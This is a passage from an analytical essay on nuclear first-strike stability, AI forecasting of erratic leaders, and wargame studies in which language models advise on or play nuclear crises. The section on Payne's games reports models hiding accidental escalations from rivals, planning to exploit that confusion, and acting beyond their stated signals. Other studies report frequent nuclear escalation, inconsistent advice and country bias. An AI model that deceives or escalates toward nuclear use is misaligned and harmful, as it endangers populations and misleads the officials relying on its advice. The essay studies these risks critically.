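The two changes make a strike look worthwhile only when combined. A government could build its tracking system and shield in a calm decade, see no ill effects, and then be tempted to attack when the rival's leader falls ill or faces a revolt.

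The result in the last box is narrow because a shield also reduces the damage from an attack by the rival, so *L* should fall too. If *L* fell to 80, the threshold would be 0.25 and the government would be indifferent. *S* should fall faster than *L*, because a shield works best against a few surviving missiles, but nobody can say how much faster.

The rival makes the same calculation. Ellsberg gave the example of a proposal to place fixed, unprotected American missiles in Europe, where the Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack. The missiles would do little to deter such an attack but would do great damage if the United States fired first. Soviet leaders would therefore have more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an American strike. AI that finds mobile launchers could put a small nuclear state in the same position. Ellsberg preferred weapons such as missile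 submarines, which can survive an attack but add little to a first strike.

In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988), Kent, DeValk and Thaler compared how badly each superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited. They found no undue instability, but warned that simply cutting the number of weapons might make things worse, because the types of weapon and how each side bases them matter more. Their finding is somewhat reassuring about large arsenals, but it applies less to a state with 40 launchers.

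The threshold also depends on what states believe. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile launchers even from a superintelligent AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite his argument but reply that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis.

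### Waiting, talking and moral limits

Ellsberg called his framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions". The rule treats the decision as a single choice between striking now and accepting the whole risk, but a real leader can usually wait and decide later.

Suppose the 25% risk is spread evenly over a ten-day crisis, or slightly less than 3% a day. A leader can strike now and lose 20, or spend a day on talks that have an even chance of ending the danger and strike only if they fail. If he tries talks, his average loss is about 13. Talking is the better choice even with only a 12% chance of success. That advantage disappears if he believes the rival will fire within ten minutes, so a false alert of an imminent launch does harm even if it barely changes the total risk.

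The rule also counts only the striking country's losses. If the leader values foreign lives as much as his own citizens', and his strike would cause losses of 100 abroad, *S* rises from 20 to 120. *L* rises to 200 if he would retaliate with equal force after an attack. The threshold then returns to 0.6, its value before the tracking system and the shield. The rule also leaves out many people's refusal to start a nuclear war at any value of *p*, and the laws and allies that might hold a leader back.

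For these reasons, the rule is better for judging whether a change raises or lowers the temptation to strike first than for predicting an attack. It does not show that any government has ever come close to its threshold.

### Why an erratic leader is hard to read

To calm a crisis, a leader has to do something he would be unlikely to do if he were about to attack, such as recalling his launchers. Suppose a steady leader would recall them nine times in ten if he meant no harm, but only once in ten, as a trick, if he were planning an attack. By Bayes' rule, if the other side had put the chance of an attack at 25%, seeing the recall should lower its estimate to less than 4%.

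An erratic leader might recall his launchers almost regardless of his intentions, say 60% of the time when he means no harm and 40% of the time when he is planning an attack. The same recall would then lower the rival's estimate of the risk of attack only to 18%. The rival also learns little from his threats. If he threatens destruction every week, analysts may ignore a threat he intends to carry out.

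A false alarm is also easier to believe. Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, but that reasoning works only against a rational opponent. An officer who thinks the enemy leader is delusional, or that a rebellious missile brigade has broken away, can no longer dismiss an alarm because the attack looks too small or pointless, since an odd attack would seem to fit that enemy.

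Messages are also less useful when nobody knows who is in charge. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) identify three sources of risk when states threaten each other with nuclear war: accidents, a leader's self-control, and his control of others. A calm message from a president helps with the second, but much less with the third if his commanders may not obey him.

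### The madman theory

Some leaders try to look unpredictable. According to the madman theory, a leader who seems irrational has an advantage in a crisis because others will believe threats that no sensible person would carry out. President Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, later wrote that Nixon used the phrase "madman theory" and wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war.

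In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces, hoping Soviet leaders would notice and press North Vietnam to make concessions. Towards the end of the alert, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols in the far north. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003) found no sign that the alert achieved its aim. The commanders who carried it out did not know its purpose, so they could not judge which of their actions might look like preparation for war. The Soviet Union was also in a border conflict with China that autumn, and its leaders could have linked the alert to that conflict instead of to Vietnam.

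One alert is too little evidence to judge whether the theory works. McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, was the first to test it on a large number of cases, using news reports to measure how mad others thought each leader was. A reputation for madness made it harder for leaders to deter challenges in general, and helped in crisis bargaining only under some conditions. McManus (2025), in a talk of the same name, gave a reason. Perceived madness makes threats more believable but promises of peace less so, especially when the reputation is very strong. A rival has little reason to give way if it expects the leader to attack anyway.

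A reputation for madness raises the rival's estimate of *p* in the rule above. As long as *pL* stays below *S*, the rival's safest course may be to give way, so acting mad may work. Once *pL* exceeds *S*, attacking looks safer than waiting. A leader who raises *p* to 0.25 can avoid a strike if the rival's threshold for attacking is 0.6, but risks one if it is 0.2. He may not know the threshold, because the rival's tracking software is secret.

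The madman theory also depends on a rival responding sensibly to a leader who seems irrational. Boys notes this dilemma in *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory*, and adds that only President Trump knows how far he is using the theory on purpose. Even if a leader is only pretending, the act is dangerous if the rival misjudges it.

Schelling recommended both reducing the risk of war and using that risk as a threat. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) describes a memo of his that President Kennedy read in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. In it Schelling argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should use them to frighten Soviet leaders with the growing danger of general war, and that destroying targets was incidental. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later objected that the Soviets might answer three weapons with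 six, and the Americans six with twelve, until one side decided to take the advantage of a full first strike. Nitze's objection seems stronger now, because software that lists launchers for a commander would make that advantage look larger.

### Can AI predict one leader?

The rule depends on *p*, and a government facing an unstable rival would like software to estimate it. Attempts go back at least to VRYAN, the Soviet program for estimating the risk of an American strike. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, RAND, 1989) used models of how a leader might reason. Modern AI can process far more information than either, including every speech a leader has given, satellite images of his residences and intercepted messages.

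The model has to predict an event with almost no history. Suppose a leader has been through five serious crises and never launched a nuclear weapon. With 95% confidence, this record rules out only launch probabilities above 45% per crisis. It favours 5% over 25%, but only by about three to one. A forecast based on that record alone should be a range from zero to 45%, which includes the 0.2 threshold and so cannot settle the decision. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the missing evidence does not exist.

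A model can use data on other leaders to predict what a rival will do. Data on hundreds of rulers in hundreds of crises may show that those who threaten war usually do not start one. But that average is least useful for a leader who worries people because he is unlike the others. The model would have to rely on the rulers who most resemble him, and different reasonable ways of choosing them could produce very different predictions.

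Rendall and colleagues cite the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne, who doubts that pattern recognition can replace an understanding of context and other people's feelings. Payne thinks a machine that assumed rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Newer systems are much better at discussing motives than those he wrote about in 2018. This makes their explanations more persuasive, but it doesn't necessarily make their forecasts of a nuclear launch more accurate.

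The leader can also mislead the model. A ruler who knows that foreign software is tracking his movements may stage public appearances, send empty convoys to his bunkers or change his habits. A forecast can also help cause the event it predicts. If a model's warning leads one side to put bombers on alert, the rival leader has more reason to launch.

Human analysts face the same shortage of evidence, and they get tired and frightened. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might be less prone to the emotions and limits of attention that distort human judgement. Software could also track the accuracy of its own forecasts on ordinary questions, such as whether a leader will appear at a parade or test a missile this month, something human experts seldom do rigorously. That record would help spot unusual behaviour, but it would not show that the software could tell which unusual behaviour comes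 before a nuclear attack.

Accurate forecasts could be dangerous too. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, Johnson warns that AI able to predict how a rival will deploy and use its nuclear forces could make a nuclear war look winnable. Such AI would lower *S* in the rule as well as inform the estimate of *p*.

### A hypothetical crisis, minute by minute

This invented crisis takes place in the mid-2030s and involves three nuclear-armed states. A superpower has AI tracking software and missile interceptors in orbit. A small regime has 40 mobile launchers and an ageing ruler who trusts nobody. The regime's large neighbour distrusts the superpower. The superpower and the regime have been in a naval confrontation for ten days.

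| Minute | What happens | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The ruler misses a live broadcast. He is unconscious during emergency surgery, and his staff say nothing. | The regime tells the superpower privately that he is ill. |
| 12 | His generals fear an attack while nobody can order a reply. They send 12 launchers out of their tunnels. | They leave the launchers in the tunnels, or announce that the move is a precaution. |
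| 20 | The superpower's model reports launch preparations with a score of 85%. It has counted the ruler's absence as a sign that he has gone to a bunker. | An analyst asks how often launchers leave without firing, and what the score would be if the ruler were ill. |
| 27 | The superpower's president refuses to strike, but lets the orbital interceptors fire without approval. | He keeps a person in the loop, or requires evidence from outside the tracking system first. |
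| 40 | A regime test unit fires an unarmed missile towards the sea, on a schedule that nobody has cancelled. | The regime cancels tests in a crisis, or announces this one. |
| 41 | The missile's engines are still burning, so the defence cannot tell how far it will fly. It fires two interceptors. One hits and the other flies on. | An officer checks the course against earlier tests and holds fire. |
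| 44 | The neighbour's radar sees the second interceptor falling towards one of its missile fields and classes it as a warhead. | The superpower calls the neighbour as soon as the interceptors fire. |
| 48 | The neighbour disperses its own launchers. The superpower's model reports these as launch preparations too. | The neighbour waits three minutes and sees that nothing has exploded. |
| 53 | The leaders of the superpower and the neighbour each hear that the other is about to fire. | Either one waits, because his submarines can retaliate after an attack. |

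At minute 53 both leaders are in the position of Schelling's householder, and either may launch for fear that the other will launch first. The two had no quarrel with each other an hour earlier, and the superpower's president had refused to strike the regime at minute 27. The war could therefore begin between two states that were not on opposite sides of the original dispute.

The uncancelled test has a precedent. Johnson mentions that the United States tested an intercontinental missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base at the height of the Cuban missile crisis.

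A sequence this long is unlikely. If each of the nine stopping points had a two-in-three chance of working, independently of the others, a crisis would get past all nine about once in 20,000 times. The real figure could be much higher because the stopping points are connected. Analysts who believe at minute 20 that the ruler has gone to a bunker will read the test missile at minute 40 as part of the same plan. Many other sequences could also lead to the same outcome. But real officials can act in ways the table leaves out, and a single phone call that reached the right person at almost any point would probably have stopped the crisis.

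### Who counts as unstable

Foreign governments have often called a leader irrational and then found they could deter him. In 1957 Mao Zedong told an audience in Moscow that even if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive and socialism would win. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964. China then built a small arsenal and promised never to use it first. Saddam Hussein fired missiles at Israel in 1991 but did not use his chemical weapons, probably in part because he feared retaliation. Leaders with frightening reputations usually want to survive, so these cases are a weaker guide to a leader who expects to die whatever he does.

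The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson argued in *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999) that the label "unstable" often reflects prejudice. He wrote that Western officials and writers treat nuclear weapons as safe in their own countries but dangerous in poorer ones, whose leaders they imagine as impulsive or fanatical. He found comparable faults in the American record, including nuclear weapons accidents.

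Prejudice of this kind directly affects the rule, because analysts who put *p* at 0.25 for a foreign leader whose actual chance of launching is 0.05 can talk their own government into a war it had no reason to fight. A model trained on their reports may reproduce the same prejudice in its own estimate of *p*. Rendall and colleagues quote Johnson's warning that AI could end up "baking the biases of states and designers" into weapon systems.

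Established powers have had unstable leaders too. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger later said that in August 1974, shortly before Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal, he told the military to check any unusual White House orders with him. He had no clear legal power to block a nuclear order. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that American politics had made China fear an attack by the United States. Milley later told the Senate that he had wanted to reassure Beijing.

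Gavin doubts that wars start through reciprocal fear at all. He finds little evidence that modern wars were caused mainly by accidents, surprise attacks or inadvertent escalation arising chiefly from military pressures. Early strategists used Pearl Harbor and the outbreak of the First World War as their evidence. But the United States knew in 1941 that its demands made war with Japan very likely, and most historians now think the First World War resulted from deliberate political choices. If Gavin is right, governments should worry more about their disputes than about the properties of their weapons.

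His evidence is a good reason to keep *p* low when relations are calm, and it suggests that settling the naval confrontation would have done more good than any of the stopping points in the hypothetical crisis. It is weaker evidence about nuclear war, because the leaders of 1914 had weeks to decide, and none of the wars in the record began with a warning that gave a president only ten minutes. A political dispute can also make a short deadline more dangerous by making a false warning believable.

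The best reply to both objections is that the danger exists even if everyone is rational. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* points out that misperception, time pressure and fear of a rival's future intentions can lead rational leaders to start wars they then lose.

Ellsberg's version of the rule shows how fear of overthrow can have this effect. He listed uprisings and other setbacks at home among the things that make peace worth less to a leader. Suppose a ruler's *L* is 100 and his *S* is 60, so that his threshold is 0.6. If he comes to expect that peace will end in his own overthrow, a loss of 50 on the same scale, war becomes 50 less bad for him by comparison. *L* falls to 50 and *S* to 10, so his threshold drops to 0.2. He is then as ready to strike as a government with good tracking and a shield, although he has neither and reasons as soundly as before.

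Weak control adds to the danger even if the ruler wants peace. In the earlier example of predelegation to 20 commanders, the chance of a mistaken launch is 18%, which is almost a rival's 20% threshold for striking first. That 18% doesn't include any risk from an unstable ruler.

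## AI models as advisers in simulated nuclear crises

An official who wants to know what an unstable rival will do next can ask a language model, software such as ChatGPT that learns from a huge body of text and answers in text. There is no public record of a language model advising a leader in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have had the models play leaders, or advise them, in simulated crises.

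### The first wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes wargames in which language models acted for invented nations. All five models escalated in some form, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Some of their stated reasons were based on deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

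In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis. The game had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed a good deal with the scenario. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models also failed to reflect meaningful differences in the character of the people they faced. A model with that weakness would be a poor adviser on an erratic leader, because it would treat him much like a cautious one.

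### Twenty-one games

Payne built a longer game for three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action. The action did not have to match the signal. Both sides chose at the same time and saw each other's choices only after the turn ended. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words. The first use of a tactical nuclear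 weapon, against a military target, was numbered 450.

Claude reached 450 or higher in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Payne also writes that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use, which Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives as 20 games out of 21. These figures can both be right, because the 95% includes every game in which either player used tactical nuclear weapons. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The paper also reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, so the two results are easy to confuse. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives a lower figure of about 75%, which is close to the average of the three models' rates.

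All of these figures for nuclear use may be somewhat too high, because they appear to include two actions numbered above 450 that are threats against cities and involve no explosion. Claude made such threats in 64% of its games but never chose all-out war.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, and after 18% of those rated 450 or above. In about 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest move they made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times.

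Payne finds the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". His scoring rules explain much of it. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and it won outright once it was five points ahead. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory unless its rival conceded at least as much. A large enough nuclear strike could also end the game before the victim had another turn, but a real country with missile submarines could still retaliate.

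### Accidents that only one side knows about

Payne's game simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's move with a more dangerous one. This could happen to any move from nuclear signalling upwards. The chance of an accident was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, and an accident raised the action by one to three steps. The side that made the move learned of the accident, but its rival saw only the higher action.

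Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, or 86%, and on 46 turns in all. That frequency mostly follows from Payne's settings, so it is less informative than the models' responses. The games averaged about 13 nuclear-level moves, and if each move has a 10% to 15% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one in a game is between 75% and 88%.

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened because this rule escalated its choices. In one game it chose a final warning before a strategic strike, one step below all-out war, and the accident raised that by one step. In the other it chose several tactical strikes, which it had described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident raised them by three steps, the most the rule allowed. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

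Payne's instructions prompted the models to consider disclosing an accident, and they could have done so in the public statement they made each turn. None ever told its rival that a move had been unintended, and several planned to exploit the confusion. In one game, Claude reasoned that the accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, because the rival could take both for parts of one plan. GPT-5.2 wrote that its own accident had opened a "'madman' window", in which the rival might believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini proposed using the same false impression to secure territory it had gained.

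The rival models mistook accidental escalations for deliberate ones. After Claude escalated by accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to a well-known human error, in which people attribute others' actions to their character and overlook their circumstances.

When a model went further than it had signalled, the move was not always an error. Suppose each nuclear-level move has a 10% chance of an accident, and a rival with an honest record deliberately goes further than it signalled only 5% of the time. If that rival exceeds its signals, the chance that this was purely an accident is about two in three. If the rival deliberately exceeds its signals 60% of the time, as Claude roughly did at high levels of escalation, the chance is only about 6%. A government that bluffs and deceives in a crisis is therefore much less likely to be believed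 when it has a real accident.

The accidents may also have made the models look more deceptive than they were. In the game with the three-step accident, GPT-5.2 signalled and chose 725, but Payne lists its action as 1,000, the level after the accident. If he calculated his other statistics the same way, he counted some accidents as broken promises. GPT-5.2's actions went well beyond its signals about 10% of the time, and accidents affected about 7% of all moves in the tournament.

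A real government could telephone its rival or recall its forces to show that a launch was a mistake. But it would have to decide within minutes, and a model that behaved as these three did would advise it to keep quiet.

### Deadlines and warnings of attack

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline would win. Eleven of those 12 ended in an outright win, six of them well before the deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in only one of six games and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 in all eight games and won six. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

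The other models did not anticipate this change. With one turn left in a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint shortly before GPT-5.2's moves ended in all-out war. The records behind these forecasts were accurate, but they came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover. An analyst could make the same mistake by predicting a cornered ruler's behaviour from his calmer years.

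Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was restrained early on because training on human ratings of its answers set a high threshold for escalation without forbidding it, but he cannot test this from outside OpenAI. He also cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them, some of which strongly encouraged escalation. In one, the leader's enemies are plotting to overthrow his government, and the prompt includes the words "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 listed "coup dynamics" among its reasons for the tactical strikes that became an all-out war.

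Another scenario resembles a missile warning. Intelligence agencies report with high confidence that the rival is preparing a massive nuclear strike, and the model is told that whoever hesitates faces total annihilation. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, accepted this and launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. Claude, playing against Gemini, pointed out that elsewhere in its briefing the intelligence on the rival had "significant gaps", and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. Its first move was to return its forces to their starting positions. These games show that two models can give opposite advice on the same warning, but one game each is too little to show that Claude is the safer adviser, and Claude later escalated and won.

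### A leader briefed as unpredictable

Payne wrote one of his two leaders, Premier Beta, to be hard to read. Beta is cunning, dramatic and fond of risk. The other side's briefing describes him as "erratic", with low predictability and a dangerously high tolerance of risk, and describes the intelligence on him as incomplete.

Models playing Beta used the description. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", much as the madman theory recommends. It treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. But Gemini won only four of its 12 games against other models.

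On the other side, GPT-5.2 described Gemini as prone to "erratic, dramatic gestures" and as having a dangerously high tolerance for risk. That description is nearly a copy of the briefing, although Payne presents the models' views of each other as emerging on their own from play. A model that rewords an intelligence assessment can look like an independent source even though it adds no information.

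In one respect the label encouraged caution, because GPT-5.2 concluded from the low predictability rating that it should expect surprises and could not rely on its forecasts. That is a sound conclusion about an erratic leader, but the caution that followed lost territory in the game. The tournament cannot show what effect the label itself had, because every game had the same two leaders and none had a steady Beta for comparison. Payne had each model play both sides, and the models' differences in style persisted, which suggests that the choice of model mattered more than the leader it was playing.

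### The same question, five times

Twenty-one games are too few to measure how consistent a model is. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses many short questions instead of long games. It is a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advises and adding sentences that raise the pressure. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

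In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended nuclear force in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

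A model's five answers to the same crisis prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two staff officers could therefore ask the same model the same question and bring their commander different advice, each with a reasonable-sounding explanation. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent model in crises, also chose nuclear use most often.

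The country a model was advising affected how often it chose nuclear options more than added pressure did. In otherwise identical scenarios, the eight models chose the nuclear options in an average of 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, by at most 8 percentage points.

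Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because some may reflect real policy. North Korean law allows the first use of nuclear weapons, and a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use them first. But the scenarios left out current alliances and gave every country the same situation, so the gap came from what the models had already learned about each country. An analyst who had such a model play North Korea in an exercise would see three times as many nuclear threats as from a model playing the United States, and might mistake this for evidence about North Korea. That mistake would raise the estimate of *p* in the first-strike rule without any new evidence.

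The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether 8% or 23% is high. Its multiple-choice format also leaves out much of what a real adviser might suggest. When the researchers added "None of the above" to some crisis prompts and reran them, the models chose it 19% of the time. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) says it would be a mistake to use the results to rank models for nuclear work.

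### When the prompt is in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of the question changes a model's advice. The model advises Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a fictional resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and Beta cannot retaliate. After nine rounds, the model chooses Alpha's last move on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch that destroys Beta and wins the game. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win and does not mention civilians or morality. Nine models each answered 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with Alpha losing, level or winning.

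When Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was losing, the rates were 97% and 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese than in English when Alpha was winning (13% against 53%), but it launched every time in French and Portuguese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

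A further experiment separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing connects nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. In Japanese, the model often raised moral costs that the prompt had not mentioned. English answers that raised such costs also rarely ended in a launch (1 of 13, compared with 11 of 17 English answers that did not). However, the reasoning and the decision come from the same process, so this does not prove that the moral words caused the restraint.

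Adding only the instruction to reason in English more than doubled the same model's launch rate, which had been 40% of runs. A programmer might add that line to make the answers easier to check, but it changed the advice about as much as switching to Japanese did.

### The game or the model

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and the results differ enormously.

| Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
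|---|---|
| Long crisis without a deadline (Payne's game) | 17% of games |
| Crisis with a deadline (Payne's game) | Every game |
| Last move, already winning, rival cannot retaliate (language study, in English) | Every run |
| One multiple-choice question about a crisis (benchmark) | Less than 2% of answers |

Part of the gap arises because each game gives a player many chances to use nuclear weapons. A player that used them on 2% of its turns would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. The first two rows may also include threats. The rest of the difference must come from the set-up, since the model is the same.

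League and Dawson (2026) reached a similar view in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, based on a small wargame of their own. Two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute, and the AI players could write any move instead of picking from a list. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

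League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives in a game and not from the models' training. Others blame training data full of Cold War writing about threats and deterrence. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and accept that they cannot tell which explanation is right. In the other studies, both seem to play a part. Payne's scoring and the language study's instruction to win both rewarded escalation, and both produced a lot of it. But models that played by the same rules behaved very differently from one another, so the rules cannot be the whole explanation.

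The importance of the objective is only partly reassuring, because a real government would have an aim when it used a model, and "settle this dispute on our terms" is a fairly ordinary one. But a real leader also has aims that no prompt mentioned, such as staying alive and keeping his cities intact, and these carried little or no weight in the games.

Models also change quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three soon, and Anthropic has since released several successors to Claude Sonnet 4. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test on a personal website, included one of these, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Despite the title, the relevant scenario is a strike on a missile battery that is about to kill 1,000 of the leader's civilians. Destroying it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were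 Iranian or Chinese, in 21 when they came from an invented country, and in none when they were American. A larger model in the same series, Opus 5.5, did not show this pattern. The samples are small and nobody has checked the work, so it is weak evidence about Sonnet 5.5. But it suggests that one model's results may not hold even for another from the same company and generation.

None of these experiments had a human leader review the model's choice before it took effect. As far as the public knows, no state lets a language model decide on nuclear use, and Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having promised some form of human control. The more realistic danger is that a tired official accepts a model's advice out of automation bias. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people's decisions in the same crisis with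 and without the model. They would also have to test the system as the government had set it up, because its instructions and documents could change the advice as much as a deadline or a change of language did in these experiments.

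## Safeguards and their limits

Each safeguard against accidental nuclear war addresses only some failures. A rule that only people may order a launch will not correct a false warning, and a second radar will not calm a ruler who expects an attack on his bunker. Many safeguards also reduce the time leaders have to decide or remove a military option.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi promised that people would control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the two countries' first joint step on nuclear arms and AI, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The promise guards against a machine starting a nuclear war by itself, but it doesn't cover any of the steps that lead to the decision.

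American law covers only "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" (2025 defence act, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*), while the 2022 policy also covers actions that inform those decisions. France and Britain have made promises as broad as the 2022 policy. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). According to the 2026 benchmark study, only Israel and North Korea have made no such promise.

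The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December, demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN record. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained, and India and Pakistan apparently did too.

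Britain and France voted against a text that quotes their own promise, possibly because of its scope. A government can keep people in charge of launch and still want software to run parts of a communications network unattended. The United States objected to "creating a global governance regime" for AI, but it did so when explaining a different vote, on military AI in general (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

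A promise that covers only nuclear launch would not have prevented the hypothetical crisis of the mid-2030s, because the errors came from tracking and missile-defence software. It would also allow software to choose a missile base as the target of a conventional air strike.

A promise of human control rules out the fully automatic retaliation that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019, so Saltini and Pan (2024) are too harsh when they warn in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that such promises may provide "little more than an illusion of safety". But a government could keep the promise with an officer whose approval is only a formality, and a rival would have no simple way to find out.

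### What Washington and Beijing have agreed since

At their September 2026 summit, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese summary repeated that AI must stay under human control, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

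After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said both sides accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This could cover conventional strikes on missile bases, which the 2024 promise did not. However, no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

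Bessent's wording also does not cover a false warning, which is not an operation, and may not cover a single interceptor fired at a single rocket, which may not count as a major one. Trump has announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

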